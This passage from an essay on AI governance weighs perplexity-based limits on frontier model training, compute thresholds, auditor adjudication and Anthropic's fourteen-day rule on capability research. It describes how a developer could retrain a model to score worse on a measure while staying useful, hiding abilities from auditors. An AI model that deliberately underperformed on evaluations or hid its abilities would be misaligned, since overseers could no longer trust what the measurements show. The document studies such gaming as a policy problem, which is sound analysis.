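Reputational pressure may have helped persuade Anthropic to publish the curve. After OpenAI published its scores, thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to do the same, and Nathan Calvin, who had earlier criticised OpenAI's reading of its own framework, wrote that Anthropic's figures were urgently needed. Thezvi feared that securities law would keep Anthropic silent until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public. Kaplan published the curve ten days before that date. Anthropic might have published it anyway,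 and Kaplan presents it as a response to Pachocki. Still, critics had an unusually simple demand, because everybody could see that OpenAI and Microsoft had published a score and Anthropic hadn't.

But a developer can publish scores without promising to stop at a given score. Kaplan writes that he is eager to work with others on shared measures, which leaves open whether Anthropic would accept a particular limit on loss.

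### Numbers that developers can get around

Once a limit exists, developers have a reason to make their scores look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability.

A developer could do this less obviously. Suppose Ostler has a model that scores 0.68 and the limit is 0.70. Ostler retrains the model so that, in one case out of a hundred, it gives the correct token a probability of only one in ten thousand. The score rises to about 0.77, which is permitted, though the model may be almost as useful as before.

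Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice flagrant tricks. The auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But it may be unclear what counts as a trick. A company could have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the model's score. The auditor would then have to decide whether the company had acted in good faith. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and note that Pachocki does not name one.

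A limit based on computing power can quickly stop identifying the models it was meant to cover. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than this in a single run, often far less, and that these included models at the frontier of capability. Their totals might be higher once later training is included. Even so, someone who used the size of a single training run to identify the most dangerous models would have missed some of them.

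How closely a measurable limit has to track danger depends on how well customers would judge without it. Suppose a developer with ten customers releases 20 models, five of them dangerous. A perplexity limit flags three of the dangerous models and four harmless ones, and all ten customers accept the result. If the developer instead promises adequate testing, each customer independently recognises a dangerous release 70 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. If a boycott needs eight customers, they will punish about two of the five dangerous releases on average and almost none of the harmless ones. With the crude perplexity limit, they would punish about one more dangerous release, but also four harmless ones.

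If the developer then shifted its efforts to the later stages of training, the limit might flag only one dangerous model in five, and the vague promise would work better. A number that is a good common standard at first can therefore become a poor one because developers know exactly what it measures.

Developers could use perplexity to decide when a model needs review, and other evidence to decide whether it is dangerous. For example, they might agree to send any model scoring below 0.70 to outside evaluators before continuing to train it. If Ostler kept training such a model without sending it to the evaluators, customers could point to a clear breach. The review would delay a harmless model, but Ostler wouldn't have to abandon it. Customers would still have to trust the evaluators to judge whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI has suggested that discussing perplexity could help the signatories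 of the White House accord develop the standards they promised.

### Limiting what researchers do

A perplexity limit restricts the models a company trains but not the methods its researchers discover. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit kept them from using those methods. Suppose that each quarter Ostler's researchers find a way to lower its score by 0.05. After a year under the limit, Ostler could lower its score by 0.2 as soon as the limit was lifted or the company decided to break its word. Someone could also leak or steal the methods and give them to a developer that never agreed to the limit.

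Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile, but note that nearly every way of slowing AI development leaves companies with resources or capabilities they could use later. Companies that moved their chips to other work could move them back, and companies that delayed releases would accumulate more capable models internally. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but such a limit would have to define which research it covered.

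Anthropic has already adopted a small rule of this kind, described in TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's blog post. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the rule an experiment.

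The fourteen-day limit is precise, but the activity it covers is hard to define. Suppose an Ostler engineer uses the new model to remove dangerous biology from the company's training data. That sounds like safety work, but if the cleaned data also makes the next model better at predicting text, the work has helped make a future model more capable. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability work. The rule covers research "aimed at" capability, which favours a company that sincerely meant to improve safety, but outsiders can't easily check what an engineer intended.

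A broader rule would be easier to check. If Ostler promised that nobody would use the new model on any training code or data for 14 days, whatever the reason, an evaluator inside the company could check its access logs for breaches. But the rule would also stop the engineer from cleaning the data, and might delay the safety research that the two weeks were meant to allow. As a narrower compromise, Ostler could publish a list of exempt projects before the model finished training. It might leave a useful project off the list by mistake, but it couldn't reclassify convenient work as safety work afterwards.

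Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That would make a common definition more important, because under the same law, a developer that counted data cleaning as safety work could begin months before a competitor that didn't.

The start of a pause can be as hard to verify as what happens during it. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, but TechTrenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. TechTrenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already reported a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Other developers could give customers firmer evidence by publishing a training run's planned start date in advance and letting an evaluator confirm when it begins.
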